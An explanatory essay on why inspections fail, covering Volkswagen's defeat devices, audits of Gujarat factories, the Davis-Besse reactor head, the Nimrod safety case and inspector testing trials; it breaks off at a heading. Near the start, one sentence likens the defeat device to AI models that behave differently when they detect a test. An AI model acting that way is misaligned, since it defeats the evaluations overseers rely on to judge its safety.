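Contag, Li and colleagues worked out how Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests (*How They Did It*). When the engine started, the software treated the car as being under test if the temperatures and air pressure were within very broad limits. It then compared the distance travelled with the shortest and longest distances possible at that moment in each test schedule. Once the car had gone outside the distance limits for every schedule, the software switched to its road settings, which reduced the emission controls.

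Later versions had ten of these profiles. For three of them, the software also checked whether the driver had turned the steering wheel more than 20 degrees from straight ahead, which nobody needs to do in a test on rollers. The software only had to avoid classifying a test as a road journey, because the opposite error just made the car run more cleanly for a while.

The laboratory could therefore run the whole schedule with accurate instruments and still have no chance of finding the excess pollution. AI models that behave differently when they detect a test pose a similar problem.

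The evidence came from researchers at West Virginia University who put measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them around California. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) compared the cars' emissions of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, with the American limit. The report did not name the cars, but a later presentation by the university (2019) did.

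| Car | On the road, compared with the limit | In the laboratory, compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times | About half |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times | Just over a third |
| BMW X5 | At or below, except about 10 times on a hilly rural route | No laboratory test |

The road tests began with warm engines. This should have made emissions lower than in the laboratory test, which includes a cold start, when emissions are usually higher. The BMW, also a diesel, met the limit on most of the same routes. Thompson and colleagues warned against generalising from three cars, and their measurements could not show why the two Volkswagens polluted so much more on the road. The university received only about $69,000 for the project.

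Regulators then demanded an explanation, and Volkswagen admitted that the cars contained *defeat devices*, the legal term for features that weaken emission controls in normal driving. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* covers diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2015. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) puts the cars' emissions in normal driving at up to 40 times the limit in *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion in penalties, according to EPA's *Announcements for Volkswagen Violations*.

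The agency had good reason to expect this kind of cheating. The Congressional Research Service lists accusations against several manufacturers going back to 1973, when Volkswagen was among those accused. But a standard exhaust test can rarely reveal software written to cheat it. Contag and colleagues examined the code directly and found possible defeat devices in 406 of 926 engine software versions.

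### Fraud, selective disclosure and honest dependence

PIP's gel, Volkswagen's software and TEPCO's painted clamps were frauds. To catch a fraud, inspectors need evidence that the company cannot stage, for example from a surprise visit, a supplier's records or a test under conditions the company cannot predict. After the Volkswagen case, the EPA told manufacturers that it would add tests to look for defeat devices, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*.

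In selective disclosure, a company gives inspectors true information but leaves out what would worry them. When TEPCO reported some cracks in a shroud but not others, its report could still be accurate about every crack it mentioned. The remedy is a rule that specifies exactly what the company must disclose, so that omitting any of it is itself an offence. American carmakers, for example, must list and justify every device that alters how the emission controls work, and state what it senses (ICCT, 2016).

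Such a rule did not stop Volkswagen, because a company willing to commit fraud can also submit a false list. But the rule makes it harder for a company to claim that nobody asked. Omissions and false statements often occur together, as in FirstEnergy's statements to the American nuclear regulator about its Davis-Besse reactor.

A regulator can also depend on a company's data when the company is hiding nothing. American carmakers certify that their own cars will meet emissions limits and test them again after production, and the FAA delegated much of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing. Surprise visits do little to correct an honest mistake in a company's analysis. To find one, the regulator needs its own experts and enough of the underlying data to repeat the most important calculations.

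A regulator can easily apply the wrong remedy because it cannot tell at first whether the errors in a company's records are honest or deliberate. The Japanese ministry kept asking TEPCO for explanations, which would have been reasonable if all the errors had been honest.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

None of these remedies works if the inspector would rather not report a violation. Auditors have a reason not to report one when the company they inspect chooses and pays them, because it can hire someone more lenient next time. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested how much this matters in the Indian state of Gujarat.

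Factories there with a high potential to pollute had to hire private auditors to measure their air and water pollution three times a year. Auditors charged about 24,000 rupees on average, but doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently reported measurements they had never made.

The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. About half kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees. Independent engineers also repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced *back-checks*, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned more than the least accurate.

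Near the end of the experiment, engineers back-checked factories in both groups. Under the existing system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in smoke, but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings, and unintentional measurement errors would not cluster there.

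Across all pollutants, back-checks under the existing system found 44% of readings above the limit, while auditors reported only about 16%. If auditors never reported a violation where there was none, they missed or concealed 65% of violations, and about a third of their clean results were false. Auditors used the same measuring methods under the new system, but by the same calculation they missed or concealed only about 14% of violations, and 8% of their clean results were false.

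This is stronger evidence than the three scandals, because the factories that got the new system were chosen at random. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the factories where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so the improvement cannot have come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that they helped, but the bonuses began at the same time for all factories in the new system. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the effect might fade after two years if the engineers doing the back-checks started colluding with auditors. Auditors still arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could run its pollution controls harder on the day of the visit.

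Average pollution fell modestly, by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because waste water became cleaner. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest factories. Those factories had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator usually threatened to close a factory or cut off its power when pollution exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but seldom did so when it was only slightly over.

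## How an incomplete inspection becomes permission to operate

In 1996 an engineer at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio inspected the reactor's lid and estimated that he had seen 50% or 60% of it. That figure comes from *USA v. David Geisen* (Gibbons, 2010), an appeal court's judgment in a criminal case about the plant. In 2001 the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that the same inspection had covered the entire lid. The NRC, which was deciding whether the reactor could keep running, counted the inspection in the plant's favour.

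FirstEnergy's statement was false, but the deception only partly explains the decision. The NRC's staff already thought the reactor was probably leaking and had drafted an order to shut it down.

### The reactor head

Water at about 600 °F (315 °C) cools the core of a reactor like Davis-Besse, and high pressure keeps the water from boiling. The water contains boric acid, which absorbs neutrons and helps control the nuclear reaction. The reactor's lid, called the *vessel head*, is an 80-ton dome of carbon steel with a thin stainless steel lining underneath. At Davis-Besse, 69 metal tubes called *nozzles* passed through it, most of them for the rods that slow or stop the reaction.

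When this water leaks out, it usually flashes to steam and leaves dry boric acid crystals, which do little harm. But if the acid stays wet, it can quickly corrode carbon steel, and the outside of the head has no lining to protect it.

Inspectors had a poor view of the outside. A steel structure surrounded the nozzles, and insulation sat only 2 inches (5 cm) above the top of the dome. Technicians pushed a camera on a pole through 18 openings around the bottom of the structure, each 5 by 7 inches (13 by 18 cm), but could not see the very top of the dome. The 1996 inspection lasted an hour because the technicians could not safely take more radiation. The engineer suggested adding access doors, but FirstEnergy put off improving access for more than a decade, mainly because of the cost, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors.

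Acid deposits made the view worse. Joints above the insulation had leaked onto the head for years, and by 1998 an uneven layer of acid covered most of it. In 2000 the deposits kept the camera out of five of the 18 openings, and a crew used hot water and metal bars to break up the deposits. FirstEnergy restarted the reactor with thick deposits still near the top. Because the engineers blamed the deposits on the leaking joints, fresh acid from a cracked nozzle would not have stood out.

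### The judgement of 1993

According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, inspectors found the first cracked head nozzle at a French reactor in 1991. American plant owners studied the problem and concluded that cracks running along a nozzle were not very dangerous, that cracks running around one were unlikely, and that routine inspections would reveal any acid corrosion of the head well before it became unsafe. In November 1993 the NRC agreed, although it reserved judgement on cracks running around a nozzle. It also encouraged the industry to develop better ways of detecting leaks, but the plants never installed any for these nozzles.

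Safety therefore depended on a visual check that could not measure cracking. A camera shows the deposits that form once a crack has gone right through the metal and started to leak. Before that, a badly cracked nozzle looks the same as a sound one. The deposits do not show how long the crack is or which way it runs. Inspectors need a method such as ultrasound to learn that. The engineering code also let them leave the insulation in place.

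The inspections were also too infrequent. Tests had indicated that wet boric acid could remove 4 inches (10 cm) of steel a year. At that rate it would get through the 6.63-inch (168 mm) head in 20 months, but Davis-Besse shut down for refuelling only every two years. Some NRC staff knew of these tests, but most did not.

Leak monitoring also offered little protection. The NRC allowed up to a gallon (3.8 litres) a minute of leakage from unknown sources. FirstEnergy later estimated that the worst corrosion came from a leak one-fortieth that size. France responded to the same kind of cracking by requiring operators to remove the insulation and examine the nozzles at every refuelling.

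### From a shutdown order to a delay

In the spring of 2001, inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around several nozzles. Such a crack can cut a nozzle in two, and the pressure would then shoot it out of the head and let the cooling water escape. In August the NRC sent plant owners a bulletin asking those with the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait. Of the twelve reactors in this group, only Davis-Besse and one other did not plan to meet the deadline.

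FirstEnergy wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor at the end of March 2002. An earlier shutdown would have lasted longer and cost more, mostly for replacement electricity. The bulletin also required the company to describe its recent inspections and anything that had limited them.

According to Gibbons, the first draft of the reply claimed that the 2000 inspection had covered 95% of the nozzles. The engineer from 1996 questioned this, and the next draft claimed a "majority". When a contractor asked what that meant, the drafter told him 90%. The letter FirstEnergy sent in September stated that the narrow gap under the insulation did not impede inspection. The engineer thought the letter overstated how thorough the inspections had been, but eventually signed the cover sheet.

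In later letters, FirstEnergy went further, claiming first that it had inspected the entire head in 1996, and then that it had inspected every nozzle except four in the centre, according to the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2006). In the agreement, the company admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements. It agreed to pay $28 million, which reflected the revenue it had gained from the delay, according to the department's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006).

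Even if the claim about the four nozzles had been true, it would have made the inspection sound better than it was. Sixty-five nozzles out of 69 is 94%, but the engineer had warned colleagues that the five in the centre were made in the same way as all the cracked ones at Oconee. The inspection had therefore missed the nozzles most likely to crack.

In September the NRC's staff concluded that Davis-Besse met only one of the five safety principles they were using, and they later doubted that it met even that one. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too.

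At the end of November the NRC told FirstEnergy that a shutdown order had gone to the agency's commissioners, and asked whether the company could do anything to change the agency's mind. The next day FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February, run the reactor 7 °F (4 °C) cooler and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle broke. The NRC accepted within days. One NRC official told GAO that the small drop in temperature was "window dressing". Staff thought the operator would make a real difference, but they learned after agreeing to the delay that the operator would also have other duties.

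### The cavity

FirstEnergy shut the reactor down in February 2002 and found several cracked nozzles, roughly as the NRC's staff had predicted. In March, after workers machined away part of nozzle 3 to repair it, the nozzle tipped to one side. More than 6 inches of steel should have held it in place, but acid had dissolved a hole the size of a pineapple beside it, through the carbon steel to the stainless steel lining.

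The lining was less than a third of an inch (8 mm) thick, and engineers had never meant it to hold back the pressure. It had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking. The NRC made a preliminary estimate that the reactor could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the head failed. The estimate was very uncertain because nobody knew how fast the cracks or the corrosion were growing.

The delay added only about seven weeks to corrosion that had gone on for at least four years. An inspection in December would have found nearly the same hole. FirstEnergy made the worst mistakes earlier, in 1998 and 2000, when it restarted the reactor without cleaning and inspecting the whole head.

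### The risk estimate and the missing record

The NRC had tried to calculate the risk of waiting. It estimated a 1 in 50 chance each year that a cracked nozzle would break and let out cooling water. For the chance that such an accident would damage the core, it used FirstEnergy's figure of 1 in 370. Multiplying the two gives about 1 in 18,500 a year, or roughly 1 in 200,000 over seven weeks.

GAO pointed out that even this risk was too high by the NRC's own guidance. The NRC generally refused licence changes that added a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year or more, and the added risk here was over five times that limit. It was also about as large as the plant's total existing risk of core damage. NRC officials replied that the situation was temporary and that they had accepted greater risks elsewhere. But the suggested limit in the guidance for relaxing a plant's operating rules was 1 in 2 million,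 a tenth of the estimate for the seven weeks.

GAO's consultants thought the true risk was even higher. The calculation covered only nozzles breaking off and ignored corrosion of the head, which turned out to be the main danger. The NRC also had not worked out the estimate's uncertainty, which the consultants believed would have been large enough to make the figure nearly useless.

The estimate also gave FirstEnergy credit for the 1996 inspection. Suppose that, before counting that inspection, there was a 90% chance that one nozzle was leaking, that each nozzle was equally likely to be the one, and that the camera would reveal a leak at any nozzle it reached. Finding no leak would lower the chance to 34% if the inspection covered 65 of the 69 nozzles, but only to 80% if it covered 55% of them. Both figures assume that the leak had already started when the inspection took place. If it started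 later, even a perfect inspection in 1996 would have left the chance at 90%.

The NRC did not record how it reached its decision, so it is hard to tell how much the estimate mattered. GAO found no minutes of the key meeting and no analysis of how FirstEnergy's offer satisfied the safety principles. Some officials told GAO they had relied largely on the risk estimate, while another had ignored it. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced the decision. The NRC disputed this, and GAO found no records to support or refute it.

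The draft shutdown order gave detailed reasons, including that nobody could verify FirstEnergy's risk estimate without inspecting the nozzles. The NRC task force observed that the letter accepting the delay contained no comparable analysis. The agency sent its assessment a year later.

The NRC objected to GAO's report, arguing that it must rely heavily on plant operators for the complete and accurate information its regulations require. NRC (2006) again called FirstEnergy's failure to provide complete information central to the affair, and noted that the agency had fined the company $5.45 million, its largest fine ever. FirstEnergy had made the danger harder to see by showing the NRC still images of clear nozzles, while apparently not handing over the videotapes of red and brown deposits until it was too late to affect the decision.

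GAO answered that the NRC could have asked for more. The NRC's inspectors at the plant had access to reports of deposits on the head, and FirstEnergy acknowledged in its own slides in November 2001 that deposits hid some nozzles. The deception explains why the NRC overestimated how much of the head FirstEnergy had seen in 1996, but not why the NRC still relied so heavily on that inspection in late 2001. Even so, GAO criticized how the NRC had reached its decision without necessarily questioning the decision itself, given what the agency knew and that no accident followed.

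### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official review, which he published in 2009. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he attributed the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe.

BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team drew up the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as independent adviser. The work cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The Haddon-Cave review called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*.

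BAE Systems had listed the aircraft's hazards but had not finished analysing them. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* quotes the review's finding that the company left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The risk of fire around the hot pipe was both open and unclassified. The two groups therefore overlapped and the percentages cannot be added, but at least 40% of the hazards still needed work.

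At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems nevertheless gave the project team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that the work was complete and ready to sign off. The project team signed it off. That November, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, which according to the review should have been a "wake up call".

Unlike the corrosion of the head at Davis-Besse, which nobody making the decision had listed as a danger, the fatal hazard on the Nimrod was already on the list. The engineers only needed to finish the analysis, or tell the people signing off that it was unfinished. They did not need a better method to find the hazard.

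### How the limits disappeared

In both cases someone had recorded the gaps in the inspection, but the people who made the decision either did not receive that record or received a weaker version. Sometimes this was dishonest, as in FirstEnergy's letters, but ordinary summarising could also omit or soften the gaps.

In 2000, Davis-Besse staff wrote a report, with photographs, describing red and brown deposits on the reactor head. The deposits were up to 1.5 inches (4 cm) thick and about 15 gallons (57 litres) in volume. The next year, an NRC team came to check how well the plant fixed its problems. The plant produced thousands of such reports a year, so the team chose which ones to read from a list of short descriptions. The entry for this report mentioned only that boric acid had leaked from the openings, and the team did not select it.

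FirstEnergy announced in its staff newsletter in April 2000 that the head had been "successfully cleaned", and an internal audit reached the same conclusion. Video from the day before the newsletter came out showed large deposits still on the head. Some employees who read the newsletter believed the whole head was clean. The newsletter's claim may simply have been careless, unlike those in the letters to the NRC.

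### Who had to prove what

The August bulletin put the burden of proof on FirstEnergy, which had to inspect by the end of the year or justify waiting. By the end of November, the burden had largely shifted to those who thought the reactor was unsafe. The NRC believed it needed direct proof of a leak to order a shutdown because of one. GAO observed that the NRC could get that proof only by shutting the reactor down and looking. When managers asked the staff about letting the reactor run until February, some were worried, but none said the cracks were likely to be bad enough for a nozzle to break off.

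Moving the burden of proof from the operator to the regulator could reverse the decision without any new evidence. Suppose everyone agrees that there is a 90% chance that a reactor is leaking. If the operator has to show that it is not leaking, the operator clearly fails and the reactor shuts down. If the regulator has to prove that it is leaking, the regulator fails too, so the reactor keeps running.

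Regulators have reason to be cautious about ordering shutdowns, because they are expensive and some suspicions turn out to be wrong. In its 28 years, the NRC had ordered only one operating plant to shut down, after finding control room staff asleep. But the suspicion in this case was unusually strong, because six out of six similar reactors had leaks. Demanding certainty also worked in FirstEnergy's favor because it had a poor view of its reactor head, and better access might have supplied the proof needed to order a shutdown.

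The Nimrod, too, kept flying as though its open hazards were under control. A hazard was open if nobody had yet shown that it was controlled. According to Bruxelles2 (2009), the review blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

### Old results as new evidence

Thirty years of flying is real but limited evidence that an aircraft is safe. If a fleet has flown 300,000 hours without a particular kind of fire, the rule of three excludes only rates above about one in 100,000 hours. Pipes and seals also age, so the early years are weaker evidence of the aircraft's current condition. If engineers believe an aircraft is safe because of its record, their belief is not a second reason to accept an unfinished safety case.

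At Davis-Besse, the NRC considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. In 1999 it spent 1,422 hours on inspection there, against an average of 2,558 at single-reactor plants in the region. This left fewer chances to find problems that would have lowered the rating. In 1990 the NRC had also approved the plant's programme for controlling acid corrosion. After finding weaknesses in the programme in 1999, it judged the planned improvements adequate but never checked whether FirstEnergy had carried them all out.

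### Does reassurance change what people do?

The evidence is mixed on whether clean results made people careless in these cases, and on whether better results would have made them act.

The low inspection hours at Davis-Besse are consistent with this idea, but staff shortages also contributed to them. The plant had only one resident inspector for about a year from late 1998, and three troubled plants in the region were taking up managers' time. GAO doubted that filling the vacancies would necessarily have led anyone to pursue the warning signs, because inspectors did not know what the acid and rust meant. NRC officials said that even if headquarters had known about the signs, the agency would have acted only if it considered them a significant safety concern.

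The people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case already thought the aircraft was safe, so the document may have changed few minds. At Davis-Besse, the NRC considered FirstEnergy's records of the 1998 and 2000 inspections too poor to count, but still allowed the delay.

Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae gave another explanation, that some safety paperwork serves to get work past an organisational obstacle. FirstEnergy's letters fit this well, since the company needed permission to run until it refuelled. The letter had not reassured the engineer who signed it despite having doubts. If a document is mainly used to obtain a signature, making it more accurate will help only if an unfavourable answer can stop the work.

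Accident reports cannot show how common this is, because investigators rarely examine a safety case closely unless the aircraft has crashed. If many safe aircraft also have safety cases with 40% of their hazards open, that figure would be little help in identifying dangerous ones.

The pollution experiment in Gujarat is stronger evidence because researchers randomly chose which factories got more honest audits. Those audits revealed far more violations, but pollution fell only modestly. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest factories, which the regulator was likely to punish once it had an honest report.

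## How these industries strengthened inspection, and what the results show

In the 1970s, American nuclear plants inspected their welds by written rules, such as how strong an echo had to be before an inspector reported it. An inspection counted as proper if it followed these rules, even if the method could not find the cracks that mattered. *Performance demonstration* replaced much of this rule-based system. Before a plant relies on an inspection, the inspector has to find cracks in test pieces, using the same equipment and procedure as in the plant.

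### Testing the inspectors

*Nondestructive Evaluation* (2008), a review by EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, attributes the requirement that inspectors demonstrate they can find flaws to leaks and poor results in blind trials. More sensitive instruments would have overwhelmed inspectors with echoes from harmless features. The NRC first required demonstrations in 1982, for one type of pipe cracking, and the American engineering code included them more widely in 1989. The plants set up a joint testing programme in 1991 and held its first tests in 1994. The NRC made demonstrations compulsory in stages from 1999.

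For reactor vessels, the programme made eight steel plates weighing more than 25 tonnes in total, with over 200 flaws whose exact sizes it keeps secret. Most candidates must find every flaw in a set of seven to ten, with few false alarms. Under the code, no more than 5% of unqualified candidates were meant to pass. A later calculation put that share nearer 1%, but also showed that at least 5% of candidates who deserved to pass would fail.

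Suppose a test has ten flaws and allows no misses. An inspector who finds half of all such flaws has a 0.1% chance of passing (0.5¹⁰). One who finds 80% has an 11% chance, and one who finds 95% has a 60% chance. The test is good at rejecting poor inspectors, but a pass rules out only detection probabilities below about 74%, at 95% confidence. Retakes make a pass weaker evidence of skill, because the inspector who finds 80% of flaws has a 43% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. EPRI reports that it took numerous attempts to get people through the tests.

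Inspectors who checked pipes for intergranular stress corrosion cracking, which follows the boundaries between the metal's grains, had to requalify every three years, and on average 57% passed. EPRI found similar results in other industries and countries, where the pass rate for experienced, certified inspectors on their first attempt at a realistic test was rarely above 50%. Some of those who failed may have been good inspectors who were unlucky, as the 60% figure suggests, but bad luck probably doesn't explain all the failures.

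Among 32 candidates for the American programme, those with more years of inspection work did no better than the others. EPRI suggests that inspectors seldom encounter a real crack and seldom learn whether they judged a signal correctly. The same was true of the inspectors who examined the 777's fan blade. EPRI recommends annual practice on realistic flaws, with feedback.

EPRI compared the programme's candidates with teams in three earlier blind trials on similar stainless steel pipes and found that detection improved steadily between 1981 and 2001. Every candidate who inspected a vessel from the inside, including those who failed, found every crack of at least a quarter of an inch (6 mm).

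It is less clear how well people perform outside the test centre. In one comparison, 12 analysts examined signals from 818 steam generator tubes under test conditions, and two others examined them under field conditions. The two groups' detection rates were almost identical, which suggests that analysts interpret signals about as well in the field as in tests. But United 232's inspector may have missed the crack because a cable was in the way, and a test of signal reading would not reveal that kind of problem. EPRI warns that qualification is not a cure-all, because inspectors still have to carry out the procedure in the plant as they did in the test.

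Preparing the part better can help more than choosing a better inspector. In a NASA trial that EPRI reproduces, three operators used fluorescent dye to look for 311 cracks in aluminium plates. They found 173, 187 and 233. Depending on the operator, a crack had to be 8 to 11 mm long for a 90% chance of detection. After the plates were etched with acid to remove metal that machining had smeared over the cracks, that length fell to between 2 and 2.7 mm, so even the worst operator on etched plates did far better than the best on unetched ones. The operators had presumably already seen the plates, but practice seems unlikely to explain a fourfold improvement.

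### PINC and PARENT

Two international blind trials later tested inspections of nickel-alloy welds, which are prone to the kind of corrosion cracking that affected Davis-Besse's nozzles. The first, the Program for the Inspection of Nickel Alloy Components (PINC), ran from 2005 to 2008. *Results of the Program for the Inspection of Nickel Alloy Components* (Cumblidge, Doctor and colleagues, 2010) reports very large differences between teams. On the pipe welds, two teams found all 27 cracks, while another team, using an experimental electrical method, found none of the ten it looked for.

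Teams whose staff and procedure were both formally qualified found between 52% and 100% of the cracks. Cumblidge and colleagues concluded that qualified teams and procedures tended to find more cracks and raise fewer false alarms. But some of this difference comes from the methods used, because most of the unqualified teams used experimental ones.

The six teams that used only conventional ultrasound for detection make a fairer comparison, because all had qualified procedures. The three teams whose staff were also qualified found 64% of the cracks on average, while the other three found 70%. The teams with qualified staff raised fewer false alarms, about 1.5 per metre of weld compared with 2.6 for the others. With only three teams in each group, neither difference is strong evidence.

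The second trial, the Program to Assess the Reliability of Emerging Nondestructive Techniques (PARENT), limited its blind tests to commercial inspection companies. *Results of Blind Testing for the Program to Assess the Reliability* (Meyer and Heasler, 2017) reports that all but one of the procedures were qualified. In the main pipe-weld trial, the teams had 403 chances to find a flaw and found it in 65% of them.

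The table compares the two trials. *Phased-array ultrasound* uses a probe with many small elements, which fire at slightly different times to steer and focus the sound. Inspectors did the eddy current inspections from inside the pipe, on the cracked surface.

| Method | 5 mm cracks, PINC | 5 mm cracks, PARENT | 10 mm cracks, PINC | 10 mm cracks, PARENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional ultrasound | 36% | 20% | 51% | 43% |
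| Phased-array ultrasound | 36% | 39% | 51% | 87% |
| Eddy current | 88% | 23% | 100% | 76% |

Phased-array inspection had improved greatly for 10 mm cracks but hardly for 5 mm ones. Conventional ultrasound had not improved. Meyer and Heasler could not explain why eddy current did worse. The PARENT figure comes from a single procedure on larger pipes, but they doubted that pipe size would matter much when inspectors worked from the inside.

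On the smaller pipes, the detection rate for 10 mm cracks ranged from 23% to 97% among qualified procedures. The choice of technology explains only part of this range. One team found 81% with conventional ultrasound and 84% with a phased array, while another found 23% and 33%, so the second team would have gained far more by adopting the first team's methods than by switching to a phased array.

One possible reason a qualified procedure found only 23% of these cracks is that PARENT's cracks tended to be shallower than those the American code calls for in its tests. A procedure could pass a test on deep cracks and still miss many that are 10 mm deep in pipe walls 35 to 40 mm thick. A certificate therefore shows only that a procedure can find cracks like those in the test.

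Both trials were easier than real work. Cumblidge and colleagues advise treating PINC's results as an upper limit, because inspectors had good surfaces and could reach both sides of the weld. PARENT also held an open trial of newer methods, but it could not measure detection because the organisers told the teams where the flaws were. *Results of Open Testing for the Program to Assess the Reliability* (Meyer, Holmes and Heasler, 2017) reports that, even with this help, the echo from a crack's tip was hard to distinguish from background noise, and the choice was partly subjective.

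### Planning for a missed crack

Aircraft engineers found a way to rely less on any single inspection. In December 1969 a US Air Force F-111 lost a wing because a steel fitting had a flaw that factory inspectors had missed. The Air Force then adopted *damage tolerance*, in which engineers assume that the structure already contains a crack that an inspector missed. They calculate how long the crack would take to grow to a dangerous size, and schedule several inspections within that time. The FAA introduced damage tolerance for new airliners in 1978.

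United 232's fan disk had no such protection. Its manufacturer had calculated a retirement age of 18,000 flights for a disk without defects, and the disk broke after 15,503.

PINC's detection rates for conventional ultrasound show how the method works. Suppose a crack deepens by 5 mm every two years and the pipe fails when it reaches 20 mm. Inspecting every two years would give inspectors three chances to find the crack, at depths of 5, 10 and 15 mm. They would miss it 64%, 49% and 33% of the time, respectively. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing it all three times is 0.64 × 0.49 × 0.33, or about 10%.

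The plant could instead inspect only once in that period, using the combination of conventional and phased-array ultrasound that one PINC team used. That team's results imply a 38% chance of missing the crack at 5 mm, 6% at 10 mm and 1% at 15 mm. If the inspection is equally likely to happen at each of these sizes, the average chance of missing the crack is 15%, slightly higher than with three mediocre inspections.

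The calculation is sensitive to both assumptions. If all the misses have the same cause, such as a crack at an angle that reflects little sound, the later inspections add much less. In the extreme case, inspectors who miss a crack at 15 mm would always have missed it earlier, and the chance of missing it every time is 33%. If the crack grows twice as fast, inspectors might check the pipe only when the crack is at 10 mm before the pipe fails, and they would miss it 49% of the time.

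Cumblidge and colleagues made a more detailed calculation from PINC's results. Inspecting every ten years improved safety by a factor of 1.1 to 1.5, depending on the procedure, and inspecting every four years by a factor of 1.3 to 2.1. If these are ratios of failure risk, even the best result only about halved the risk. They used crack growth rates for stainless steel and recommended repeating the calculation for nickel alloys. They suggested that plants may need to inspect at every refuelling shutdown where cracks grow very fast.

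Damage tolerance also depends on engineers understanding how cracks grow. In the Aloha Airlines accident, many small cracks joined up suddenly, leaving far less time for inspection than engineers had expected. In 2010 the FAA responded to this kind of damage by requiring manufacturers to set a limit on each large airliner's flights or hours, beyond which the evidence no longer supports its maintenance programme. To fly an aircraft past that limit, an airline needs the manufacturer or someone else to produce evidence for a longer one, even if it inspects the aircraft more often.

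### Controlling the process

Testing a practical number of vials could not show that a batch of drugs was sterile, so manufacturers came to rely mainly on *process validation*. They show in advance that a particular heating cycle kills enough microbes, then check that every batch received that cycle.

Suppose every two minutes at 121 °C kills 90% of the most heat-resistant spores still alive. If each bottle starts with 100 of them, an average of ten survive after two minutes, one after four and 0.1 after six, so about one bottle in ten still contains a live spore. After 16 minutes, about one bottle in a million does.

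The estimate of one surviving spore in a million bottles is an extrapolation, like the one that failed for Cutter's polio vaccine, because nobody can observe a rate that low. Manufacturers therefore look for the conditions that would make the extrapolation fail. They measure the temperature in the coolest part of the load, put very resistant spores there, and repeat the trial. They also add a safety margin to the heating time.

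In the 1970s, the Newcastle hospital laboratory used spores to detect dozens of failed autoclave cycles, almost all of which sterility tests missed. These results are good evidence for checking the process. Regulators in Europe and the United States now let some manufacturers release heat-sterilised products without a sterility test if the records show that the cycle ran correctly.

Validation would not have saved the patients at Devonport if the operators had still departed from the approved cycle and nobody had compared the records with it. Validation also does not protect against a hazard outside the process. A perfectly controlled sterilising cycle would not have removed the contaminant in heparin, because it came in with the raw material and was not alive.

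### Reactor heads after Davis-Besse

The remedy after Davis-Besse was mostly more thorough inspection. In February 2003 the NRC ordered operators of similar reactors to examine the bare metal of the vessel head and to check the nozzles with ultrasound, eddy current or dye. It based the frequency of inspection on how long and how hot each head had run, and required checks of the most vulnerable heads at every refuelling. This removed the main weakness of the old visual checks, which could reveal a cracked nozzle only after it had leaked.

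The new regime was tested at Davis-Besse itself. FirstEnergy had replaced the damaged head with an unused one from an abandoned plant, but the replacement's nozzles were made of the same vulnerable alloy. In 2010, after about six years of operation, inspectors found flaws in 24 of the 69 nozzles. At least one had leaked, but there was no cavity like the one in 2002. The inspection worked as intended, although ideally inspectors would have found the cracks before any leaked.

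The NRC itself was slower to reform. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*, the task force made 51 recommendations in September 2002, senior managers endorsed all but two, and the agency had a plan for the most important by March 2003. A year later, GAO found that more than half of the planned reforms were unfinished.

The number is a crude measure, because requiring proper inspection of the reactor head probably did more for safety than many of the other reforms combined. GAO's more serious complaint was that the plan did not do enough to help the NRC spot a plant whose safety was deteriorating, decide when to shut a plant down, or check in later years that its reforms had lasted. The weakness in shutdown decisions had allowed Davis-Besse to keep running when NRC staff already suspected a leak.

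### The 2020 law and the door plug

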